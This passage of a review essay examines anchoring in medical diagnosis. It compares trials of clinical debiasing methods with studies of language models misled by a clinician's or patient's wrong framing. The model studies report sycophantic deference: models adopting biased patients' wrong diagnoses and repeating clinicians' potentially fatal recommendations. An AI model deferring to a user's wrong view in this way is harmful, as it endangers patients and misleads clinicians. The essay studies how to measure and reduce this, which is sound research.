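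These categories are close to those in MedEinst, whose distinction between unmentioned and barely analysed findings can subdivide "ignoring". Coders should also note whether the case supports the model's reason for discounting a finding. Obesity is a reasonable explanation if the patient is obese, but if nobody has mentioned the patient's weight, the model has assumed a fact to keep its diagnosis.

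At least two people should code each explanation without knowing which arm it came from. To avoid hindsight bias, they also shouldn't know whether the final answer was right. Martínez and Martínez suggest a similar analysis for doctors who think aloud. They would take a doctor's dismissal of contrary findings as a sign of confirmation bias. If a first impression influences how the doctor sees the case, but the doctor doesn't treat evidence selectively, they would consider that closer to anchoring.

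A model's explanation may not describe what actually determined its answer. A simple check is to delete one finding and run the case again. If the model's answers are the same with and without the BNP result over many runs, it probably wasn't using the result, even if its explanation cites it. For this to work, each finding should appear only once in a case, unlike in the triage conversations.

### Is it the order or the content?

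A framing might mislead because it comes first, or wherever it appears, as the distracting findings largely did in the experiment on medical students. A version of arm B with the framing after the findings would distinguish these explanations. If accuracy were 86 percent in both versions, the loss would come from the framing's content, and moving it wouldn't help. If accuracy rose to 90 percent with the framing last, the loss would come from its early position. The order of the findings should also vary from case to case, so that the strongest one doesn't always come last.

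Kesmen and colleagues tested the effect of order by changing which real findings came first. They created 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe diseases, and had a model interview every patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first disease and the other with three from the second. GPT-5.6 named the disease in the opening 65 percent of the time and the other disease 32 percent of the time. For Gemma-4 the figures were 58 and 41 percent. Each disease supplied the opening in one of the two interviews, so differences in severity or ease of recognition can't explain the gap. They could explain a gap in the main part of the benchmark, where the most severe disease always supplied the opening.

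Anchoring probably doesn't account for the whole 33-point gap, because the opening gave the model three findings about one disease, but the model had to ask for the findings about the other. In a separate analysis of four open-weight models, a fresh model call read the questions and answers so far and listed the diagnoses they supported. The opening disease led an equally severe one by 8 points at the start (confidence interval 3 to 13) and by 16 at the end of the interview (2 to 29). Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the models chose questions that favoured the opening disease. That is plausible, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the fresh call also read the opening first, so it may have anchored too.

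A fixed script avoids this difficulty because every arm contains the same findings, but it can't show whether a model looks for evidence selectively. *MTDiag* (2026) detects this by mapping each of the model's questions to the symptoms of a particular disease. In its example, a patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The examiner suspects migraine and asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history. The examiner asks nothing that would point to arteritis and diagnoses a tension-type headache. An evaluator could add an interactive version of the test to measure selective questioning, and report its results separately from those of the four arms.

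### Other threats to validity

A model may have seen published cases and their answers during training. If it remembers an answer, it will do well in every arm, and the differences between arms will shrink. With an edited case, it may instead give the original version's answer from memory, which would look like anchoring. New cases are the best protection, especially if they use invented facts. Kumaran and colleagues made up 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 17 percent of the time when it could see that answer and 33 percent when it couldn't, much as it had with real cities. An equivalent here would be a fictional machine with a repair manual in the first message.

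**Information lost in splitting.** Dividing a case into messages can change its wording or drop details. The models that Laban and colleagues tested lost little from this on average, but some losses were large. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72 to 53 percent on the Python tasks through rewording alone. The proposed test avoids this problem because arm A uses the same sentences as the other arms. An evaluator who starts from existing cases should compare arm A with the original text for each model, since the three weakest models in that study kept only 86 to 92 percent of their original scores.

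**Simulated users.** A language model that plays the user can reveal too much or too little. Errors by the simulated user or the automatic scoring hurt the tested model in fewer than 2 percent of the conversations that Laban and colleagues inspected, but even that rate matters when the effect of interest is only four points. Kesmen and colleagues had to abandon one version of an experiment because the simulated patient kept reporting a symptom that they had deleted from its record. Scripted messages remove this risk but leave the model's questions unanswered.

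**Answer options.** The final question should be open-ended. If it lists a clot among the possible diagnoses, the model sees that alternative just before it answers, which may hide the anchoring the test is meant to measure. *ROUNDS* compares diagnosis with and without options for a related reason, which is that real users rarely supply them.

**Scoring open answers.** The evaluator should decide in advance which answers count as correct, and at what level of detail. *MTDiag* requires a match with a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The standard must also stay the same throughout the conversation, which it didn't in the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues. The evaluator should also separate wrong answers that keep the earlier framing from those that don't. For example, a model whose final diagnosis is pneumonia is wrong, but it hasn't kept to the heart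 failure framing.

**Model judges.** A language model can match most free-text answers to the answer key, but several judges may all be wrong even when they agree. In the triage study, the six models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the correct levels. A judge with the same weaknesses as the tested model could accept the same poor reason for dismissing a finding. People should check a random sample from every arm. The tested models shouldn't judge their own answers, and they shouldn't help select the cases, as three did in MedEinst.

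When a model abstains, an arm can look better or worse depending on the scoring, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in MINT. Reports should give each arm's shares of correct answers, answers that follow the earlier framing, other wrong answers and abstentions.

Stopping at the first correct answer, as Laban and colleagues did, hides later reversals and rewards lucky guesses. When Kesmen and colleagues asked for a list of diagnoses after every turn, the share of true diseases that had appeared in at least one list rose by 6.6 points after the model would normally have stopped. The share for closely matching wrong diseases rose by 6.1 points, so most of the apparent progress was chance. Arm D should use the last answer to measure accuracy and the first only to calculate the recovery rate.

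Small differences in the prompt could plausibly affect the results more than the framing does. In *CLIMB*, the open-weight models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions when the count of questions asked so far was in the opening instructions, and after 17 to 20 in the main runs, where the count followed each of the patient's answers. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways. The evaluator should keep the wording and placement of every instruction identical across arms and repeat the whole test with at least one other phrasing.

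## Timeouts and checklists in medicine, and what trials of them found

Doctors have tried to prevent anchoring and premature closure with planned pauses, checklists, rules and structured second looks. Most trials of these methods are small and use written or simulated cases. On average, the methods help a little. Making doctors consider particular diseases or findings has worked better than warning them about biases, which has mostly failed.

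### The procedures

| Method | What the doctor does | When | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic timeout | Stops, questions the working diagnosis and considers alternatives | Before the patient leaves, at a handover, or after a set time | Premature closure |
| General checklist | Answers questions about how they reached the diagnosis | During a timeout or before deciding | Premature closure and confirmation bias |
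| Symptom-specific list | Reads a list of possible causes of the main symptom | At the start of a case or during a timeout | Never thinking of the right diagnosis |
| Cognitive forcing strategy | Follows a rule, such as looking for a second diagnosis after finding one | Whenever a particular bias is likely | Depends on the rule |
| Guided reflection | Sorts the findings for and against the diagnosis, then does the same for alternatives | After a first diagnosis | Ignoring or misreading findings |

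*Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (Ely and Graber, 2016) recommends a timeout even when the diagnosis seems straightforward. The physician starts with general questions. Did I accept the first diagnosis that came to mind? Did the patient arrive with a diagnosis that may be wrong? Does anything not fit? Did I take the history and look at the X-rays myself? The physician then reads a list of causes for the patient's main symptom. The list for breathlessness has 31 entries, roughly in order of frequency, with marks beside those that doctors often miss. Heart failure is eighth, so a doctor who had settled on a heart failure flare would see a clot in the lung listed next.

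Ely and Graber say this takes less than two minutes, and suggest reading the list aloud because patients often add useful details. They acknowledge that there is much less evidence on preventing diagnostic errors than on their causes. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes the timeout as a team exercise. It singles out busy emergency shifts and handovers, where a new team may inherit a diagnosis without questioning it.

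In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed general checklists to prompt deliberate thinking and symptom-specific checklists to aid memory.

Guided reflection takes longer. In the heart failure example, the doctor would go back through the case and list the findings that support a flare, then those that don't fit, such as the normal BNP. The doctor would next name other possible diagnoses and check each against the same findings before deciding whether to change the original diagnosis.

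### Training people to catch their own biases

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 senior medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, and favouring a diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind (availability bias). The students practised monitoring their own thinking and applying a countermeasure. A control group of 46 had the same time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed six cases in an exam.

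Two of the cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger as well as a broken hand. Among the trained students, 52 percent looked for it, compared with 48 percent of the others. In two other cases, an uncommon disease resembled a common one, and 45 percent of each group made the correct diagnosis.

The last two cases had only one diagnosis, but 64 percent of the trained students and 77 percent of the untrained ones named a second. In both groups, that was a larger share than had looked for a second diagnosis in the first pair of cases, which did have one. Training that only made students search more would have helped in the first pair but done harm in the last two.

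Sherbino and colleagues didn't randomise the students in this trial, and their sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 points. The effect of a single seminar may also wear off within three weeks, although their earlier pilot study found no effect immediately after training either.

A prompt at the moment of decision doesn't rely on the doctor's memory. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a prompt called SLOW, which has doctors consider whether they are sure, what is lacking and how the findings link together, what if the opposite is true, and what the worst case would be. The question about the opposite is aimed at anchoring. Doctors and students worked through ten online cases designed to trigger biases, and half of the participants had to complete the SLOW prompts after each case.

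Those with the tool got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without it got 3.1. O’Sullivan and Schofield think the trial may have been too small, because about three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. But they had hoped for an improvement of ten percentage points, or one case in ten, and the confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the tool to 0.45 more. The improvement they hoped for is therefore unlikely among the people who finished.

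The tool also added only about 11 seconds per case, a difference that was not statistically significant, so some participants may have just clicked through it. In separate interviews with 20 doctors and students, those who tried SLOW liked it and felt it made them more careful. Their treatment plans became safer in some cases where the diagnosis stayed wrong. But a doctor's sense that a prompt helped is poor evidence that it improved the diagnosis.

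### Lists help when the right diagnosis is on them

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients, all short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests for each patient before deciding. One group just gave a diagnosis. A second wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them. The rest did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses, which contained the correct one for half of their cases. They knew that the correct diagnosis might be missing from the list.

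| Condition | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 49% | – | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Same, with a list that includes the correct diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Same, with a list that omits it | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4:20 |

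After adjustment for the difficulty of the cases, a list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 points (confidence interval 11 to 34), while a list that omitted it lowered accuracy by 3 points, with an interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. On the central estimates, a list would improve accuracy overall if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about 12 percent of cases. At the pessimistic end of both intervals, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. A list of common causes could probably meet even the higher threshold in ordinary practice, but it would not help a patient with a rare disease.

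Students given a list were more confident whether or not it contained the answer. Those whose list left out the answer were noticeably more confident than students with no instructions, but slightly less likely to be right.

Students who were told only to write down alternative diagnoses listed the correct one in 69 percent of cases but chose it in 53 percent, so in at least 16 percent of cases they considered the right answer and rejected it. Considering an alternative can prevent premature closure, but it doesn't ensure that the doctor weighs the evidence properly.

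Trials of other checklists have mixed results. The table draws on a summary by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Checklist | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for reading an ECG | Cardiology fellows | 0.39 errors on average with the checklist, 1.04 without |
| Steps for a heart examination | Internal medicine residents | Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but only when residents could get more information while using it |
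| Steps for reading a chest X-ray | Medical students | Accuracy in detecting abnormalities rose from 42% to 50% |
| List of diagnoses | Primary care physicians treating real patients | No significant difference |
| List of diagnoses or debiasing questions | Medical students | The list helped, especially in difficult cases; the questions had no significant effect |
| ECG checklist or debiasing questions | Residents and cardiology fellows | No significant difference between either checklist and none |

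The last two trials compared the two kinds of checklist directly, and their results conflict. The heart examination result is relevant to anchoring because a doctor who has collected findings with one disease in mind may have missed the ones that matter, and rereading the same notes won't reveal them.

### Guided reflection

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tried to create a bias and then remove it. In Rotterdam, 36 internal medicine residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they worked through those four again using guided reflection. Each diagnosis was scored from 0 to 4.

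| | Quick diagnosis, other cases | Quick diagnosis, look-alike cases | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents showed the expected bias, and reflection removed most of its effect on their scores. The first-years instead did better on the look-alike cases, but reflection improved their scores too. Reflection therefore seems to help people diagnose whether or not a bias has misled them.

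Everyone reflected on a case they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain might have come from simply trying a second time. The bias came from remembering a different patient, so it isn't quite anchoring.

Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) reviewed 28 studies in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and judged guided reflection the most consistently successful method. All five studies of guided reflection reported some benefit, but overlapping research teams ran four of them, and the review couldn't separate the effect of reflection from that of spending longer on a case. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly later tested guided reflection on medical students and found no effect on accuracy.

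Extra time is probably not the whole explanation. *Diagnostic Errors* found that postgraduate trainees given 30 minutes for a set of cases made no fewer errors than those given 15. But the trainees with 30 minutes used little of the extra time, averaging 68 seconds per case compared with 52 for the others.

### The pooled estimate

The studies that Lambe and colleagues reviewed were too few and too varied to combine into a single result. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies of tools that doctors could use at work, some of them with students. The results varied a lot, mostly because of three studies that had offered training with the tool before measuring its effect. Without those three, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), enough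 to move a doctor from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of doctors working without a tool.

Staal and colleagues consider this small but clinically important. They found no significant differences between subgroups, and couldn't identify any feature that made a tool work better. The tools may still differ, since comparisons between groups of small trials can easily miss a real difference. But for now, the case for supplying content over giving general warnings rests on individual trials.

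### Timeouts on real wards

The benefit in practice may be smaller still because, as AHRQ points out, working doctors use checklists inconsistently, while participants in an experiment have to use them on every case. Checklists can also take time and lead doctors to order more tests.

Trials of timeouts with real patients are rare. Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, tried something close to a timeout at a hospital in Illinois. For three months, senior residents managed patients as usual, and 25 of these patients served as controls. For the next three months, the residents were supposed to work through a pocket card whenever a patient still had no clear diagnosis 24 hours after admission. They used the card on seven patients and spent about 20 minutes on each. Lack of time was the main reason they didn't use it more.

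Six of the seven patients received a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 25 controls. The difference was not significant after adjustment for age and sex, and several of the new diagnoses refined earlier ones, such as pneumonia becoming aspiration pneumonia. Walayat and colleagues didn't establish whether the new diagnoses were more accurate.

A more basic problem with the trial as a test of anchoring is that residents used the card only when they were already uncertain. A doctor who was wrongly sure that a patient had a heart failure flare would never have taken the card out. A timeout triggered by an event, such as a handover or discharge, doesn't depend on the doctor having doubts.

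Doctors can also ask a colleague to check their work. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which systematic cross-checks between emergency physicians were associated with fewer adverse events. A colleague may notice what the first doctor missed, but could also anchor on the working diagnosis if they hear it first.

### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge?

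Researchers disagree about why doctors make these errors, and therefore about what to teach them. One side blames habits of reasoning, mainly because few of the 100 diagnostic errors that Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected came from inadequate knowledge. A recent teaching guide, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, takes the same view. It cites a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better on five cases designed to trigger those biases. Sherbino and colleagues did not find such an improvement, and the groups in Chew's study may have differed from the start.

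O'Sullivan and Schofield add that their cases required no advanced knowledge, yet experienced doctors made the same mistakes as students. That is a fair point for some of the cases, but the one that nearly everybody got wrong required knowledge of how to use base rates.

Others think that doctors misdiagnose mainly because they don't know enough about the diseases in question. The best evidence for this view is *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised experiment with 91 residents in Brazil. The residents practised telling apart either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice, and received feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards one disease from either group and then gave them look-alike cases. According to AHRQ PSNet, residents without the relevant practice were twice as likely to give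 the biased diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 40 percent lower.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, a study of 62 Dutch medical residents, supports the same conclusion. Residents who knew more about the findings that distinguish similar diseases gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 for the rest. The researchers measured what residents already knew instead of teaching some of them, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways.

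Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, questions whether some of these errors are biases at all. In the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, a distracting finding misled students, but Norman argues that to the student the distractor is "simply one more piece of clinical information". A program applying Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of the wrong disease after receiving that information, and nobody would call the program biased. Norman says he confirmed this by having an AI model work through one of the cases. He also repeats his long-held view that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces errors.

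His argument is a good reason not to treat every error caused by a misleading detail as a bias, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole experiment. Even if the distractor should have some weight, students may not have given it the right weight, and Norman reports no probabilities from his check. Bayes' rule also can't explain any effect of the distractor's position. Norman accepts this but considers that effect small. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it doesn't explain why students read faster after an early distractor.

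The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Brazilian residents who lacked the relevant practice showed a bias, and the practice protected against it. Al Essa and colleagues name lack of knowledge as a reason people are susceptible to bias. The trials support Norman most clearly on the practical question of what to teach, since the evidence is better for teaching about diseases than for teaching about biases.

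### What the more successful methods had in common

The methods that worked best gave doctors specific things to consider, such as a list of diagnoses, an ECG checklist or practice with look-alike diseases. Asking "are you sure?" gives a doctor no new ideas. The list in the Berlin trial contained only names, so it couldn't have taught the students about diseases they didn't know, but it probably reminded them of ones they did. Ely and Graber describe failing to think of the correct diagnosis as the most common reason for a diagnostic error, and neither side of the dispute quite covers this failure.

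Giving doctors a specific task on the case also seems to work better than warning them. In one study that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, warning doctors about misleading details had no effect, but having them reconsider the diagnosis without the misleading detail improved accuracy. In two others, people who considered alternatives while diagnosing did better than those told to go with their first impression or given no particular instructions. But the Berlin students gained little from a similar instruction, so doctors may need to check each alternative against the findings, as guided reflection requires, rather than just name it.

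## The same interventions given to models as prompts and reviewers

The residents in Illinois rarely used their pocket card because they lacked time, but a developer can make a model go through the same steps in every conversation. Each method from medicine has a natural counterpart for models.

| Method for doctors | Version for a model | In the heart failure example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about biases | An instruction that the user may be wrong | "The doctor's diagnosis may be mistaken." |
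| General checklist or guided reflection | Fixed steps to complete before answering | List the findings and say which diagnosis each one supports |
| List of possible diagnoses | An instruction to consider alternatives | Name three other causes of breathlessness |
| Timeout | A message at a set turn, or extra reasoning before the answer | Reconsider the diagnosis after the X-ray result |
| Second opinion | Another model that criticises or replaces the answer | A second model reads the conversation and makes its own diagnosis |

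Some of these interventions help models that were given a wrong framing, but few of the tests also measure how much the interventions hurt performance when the framing was right.

### The damage before any remedy

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, since some models ran at several reasoning settings. Each model listed three to seven possible diagnoses and recommended next steps, 20 times per case. It did this from the case alone, and again with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps attached. The "expert" clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. In the "adversarial" version, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with bad ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

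The adversarial input lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average, even though every model had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Gemini 3 Pro's share barely fell, while GPT-4o's fell by 29.8 points. The expert input raised the average share by 20.4 points, partly because a model could get credit for copying the clinician's list.

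This framing is milder than "heart failure flare" because the clinician doesn't insist on one wrong diagnosis. It is closer to the Berlin trial's list without the right answer, which lowered students' accuracy by about 3 points.

A patient who argues for a wrong diagnosis can do much more damage. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases, each with three rounds of conversation. The biased patient favoured one of the wrong answer options, stressing the findings that fitted it and playing down the others but omitting none. Compared with a neutral patient, the biased patient lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing.

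Between 47 and 81 percent of the models' errors matched the patient's idea, compared with a third if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. But the researchers had the patient suggest the most tempting wrong option, which would have accounted for more than a third of the errors even without the suggestion. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

Authority makes a wrong suggestion more harmful. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ChatGPT diagnosed 57.5 percent of 200 cases correctly with a neutral prompt, 43.5 percent with a misleading cue and 28.5 percent with an authoritative one. Gemini, Grok and Claude showed the same pattern.

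### Warnings

BiasMedQA, a 2024 benchmark by Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, added classic cognitive biases to US medical licensing questions, according to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*. The team tried warning models about the bias and showing them examples of it. Srirag and colleagues list BiasMedQA among the studies in which standard remedies did not eliminate such effects.

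Newer models still have this problem. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested telling models that added context might be false or misleading and that they should rely on the original clinical facts. For the more harmful of two types of misleading context, this instruction lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points in three models, but 28.5 to 57.4 percent of attacks still succeeded.

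The warning also had a cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 30.7 to 38.3 percent on questions with the more harmful context, but fell from 85.3 to 81.5 percent on questions with no misleading context. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common misleading context is. If a remedy gains G points when the context is misleading and loses L points when it isn't, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of misleading cases exceeds:

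break-even share = L / (G + L)

Here that is 3.8 / (7.6 + 3.8), or one third. For the milder type of context, where Gemini gained only 3.5 points, it is just over half. The loss is about 23 questions out of 600, so some of it could be chance.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports a larger drawback. Its 585 questions about cancer each rest on a false assumption, and no frontier model, including GPT-5, corrected the assumption more than 43 percent of the time. Precautionary prompts, improved with an automatic optimiser, raised this to 80 percent. But the models also reported false assumptions in 41 percent of 150 questions that had none, and their performance on other medical benchmarks fell by 10 percent in relative terms.

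The difference between 80 and 41 is 39 points. If a model started at 43 percent with hardly any false alarms, the prompt would make it object more often without making it better at telling sound questions from unsound ones.

Results were more encouraging in a study led by Mount Sinai, where brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent and 19 of 20 models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). But the study tested how models respond to prepared clinical instructions, not whether they revise a diagnosis.

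### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

The most promising prompts include information about the person giving the opinion. Lopez and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One described the user as an inexperienced clinician, another added to the clinician's input a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", and the third did both.

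Without these prompts, the adversarial input lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 percent for GPT-5, from 70.5 to 67.3 for Claude and from 76.6 to 73.7 for Gemini. All three prompts closed this gap for GPT-5 and Gemini, and the first also closed it for Claude. None of them reduced the benefit of the expert input. The study is one of the few to test a remedy on both right and wrong framings.

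The result makes sense as the reverse of the authority effect, since an unsure doctor's opinion deserves less weight. By that logic, the expert's list should also have lost some influence, but it didn't, perhaps because a list of up to seven diagnoses has room for both the clinician's ideas and the model's own.

The prompts helped less with ranking the correct diagnosis first. With adversarial input, GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all on this measure. Claude ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9 percent of answers without the prompts and in 40.3 to 43.0 percent with them. The paper reports that 43.0 percent was still significantly below Claude's rate without a clinician, while 40.3 percent was not. That makes sense only if the rate without a clinician also differed between prompts, so part of the apparent recovery may come from a lower baseline.

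The prompts also made models less likely to repeat the clinician's harmful recommendations, mainly the less dangerous ones. The share of recommendations repeated in at least one of 20 runs fell from 53 to 21 percent for those that could cause mild harm, but only from 30 to 24 percent for those that could kill. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated 51.9 percent of the potentially fatal recommendations, up from 40.7 percent. These percentages fit 14 and 11 recommendations out of 27, so the increase may be due to chance.

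Lopez and colleagues suggest software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty. This has the same weakness as the Illinois pocket card, because a doctor who is wrongly sure of heart failure won't flag anything. Adding the line automatically would avoid that, and the expert results suggest it would do little harm. But it would attribute to clinicians doubts they hadn't expressed.

### Checklists and alternatives

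Zuo and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt in consultations with biased patients. The warning told the model to look for bias in what the patient said. The alternatives prompt told it to consider all relevant medical aspects before responding. The checklist told it to separate objective facts from subjective claims before deciding. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

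| Model | Accuracy with no remedy | Warning | Alternatives | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |

Only the alternatives prompt helped every model, by about 4 points on average. It recovered roughly half of the accuracy that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost to the biased patient, but only about an eighth of what GPT-3.5 Turbo lost. The checklist made four of the six models worse. The patient's favoured diagnosis was wrong in every biased consultation, so these figures don't measure how often a prompt would make a model reject a patient's correct diagnosis.

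Telling a model to check the user's reasoning can also lower its accuracy. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of a preprint by Jeong and colleagues, describes a test of ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Telling them to verify the reasoning first helped some, had no effect on others and made four worse. The summary attributes the harm to weak reasoning, which leads a model to use the extra steps to justify the user's mistake. That is plausible, and three of the four models that Zuo's checklist harmed were the smaller ones, but the accuracy results alone don't establish the cause.

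Another possibility is that the prompt directs the model to the wrong part of the message. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that asserting an answer steered models more than fabricated evidence did. If most of the effect comes from the words "heart failure" alone, checking the doctor's argument for heart failure won't remove it. This varies between models, however. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, when a clinician backed a plausible wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct answer 74 percent of the time if the clinician offered no reasons and 43 percent if they did. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct answer 17 percent of the time if the clinician offered no reasons and 46 percent if they did.

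The triage study tested a longer checklist, known as plan-and-solve prompting. The model had to understand the patient's complaint, extract the vital signs, red flags and other relevant facts, choose the matching branch of the triage rules, and apply it. Qwen-3.5-9B did slightly better with this checklist than with the plain prompt, but the four larger models did worse. No model's scores rose as the conversation went on.

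That checklist's last step told the model to pick the most urgent level that fit, which could change its answers even if it hadn't read the evidence any better. The plateau may also have a cause other than anchoring, in which case eliminating anchoring wouldn't have removed it.

### Reasoning longer and taking a vote

A model's nearest equivalent to a pause is reasoning at length before it answers. In the triage study, this slightly helped the small Gemma-4-E4B but lowered the scores of the four larger models. Lopez and colleagues found that it helped GPT-5, which lost 10.4 points from the adversarial input without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent trend.

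Another option is to sample the model several times and take the most common answer. Srirag and colleagues did this with five samples per conversation, and it didn't raise the plateau either. Voting can remove random mistakes but not a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose the model gives the correct triage level for one patient in 60 percent of samples. If the samples are independent, a majority of five is correct 68 percent of the time. For another patient, the model gives the correct level in 30 percent of samples and the same wrong level in the other 70 percent. Voting then lowers the chance of a correct answer to 16 percent.

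Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because it makes the model's most probable answer more likely. When Zuo and colleagues lowered it with biased patients, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B fell by as much as 13.3 points.

Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the six triage models tended to make the same ones. On the clinician-written conversations, their combined vote did worse at the later checkpoints than after the first four turns.

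Voting works better against errors that appear only in some runs. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated 5.3 percent of the clinician's potentially fatal recommendations, down from 32.1 percent, and 9.7 percent of the severely harmful ones, down from 41.0 percent. The filter also removed 20.5 percent of the expert's helpful recommendations.

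These reductions seem to overstate the benefit to a user who gets only one answer, because the figures before filtering count a harmful recommendation if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. A recommendation with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each run has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20. A majority vote also cannot remove recommendations that a model repeats in most of its runs, as GPT-4o did with 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal ones.

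### A second model as judge

Zuo and colleagues also let one model talk to the patient and had a second, o1-mini, read the whole consultation and make the diagnosis. With a biased patient, this raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six models and lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. The paper describes this as recovering 90 to 139 percent of the lost accuracy for those five models.

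That overstates how well the second model resists bias, because o1-mini is also better at diagnosis and raised accuracy even with neutral patients. A fairer measure is how much accuracy falls under each arrangement when the patient is biased instead of neutral. The table shows these differences, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model that talks to the patient | Loss when it also makes the diagnosis | Loss when o1-mini makes the diagnosis |
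|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 points | 12.4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 points | 11.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 points | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 points | 14.8 points |

The second model roughly halved the loss for the four weaker models, hardly changed it for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and increased it for GPT-4o. When o1-mini talked to the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points, so something in the other models' consultations made it more vulnerable. Those models may have asked worse questions, or their replies may have endorsed the patient's idea, so that o1-mini read the wrong diagnosis from two apparent sources.

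### A second model as critic

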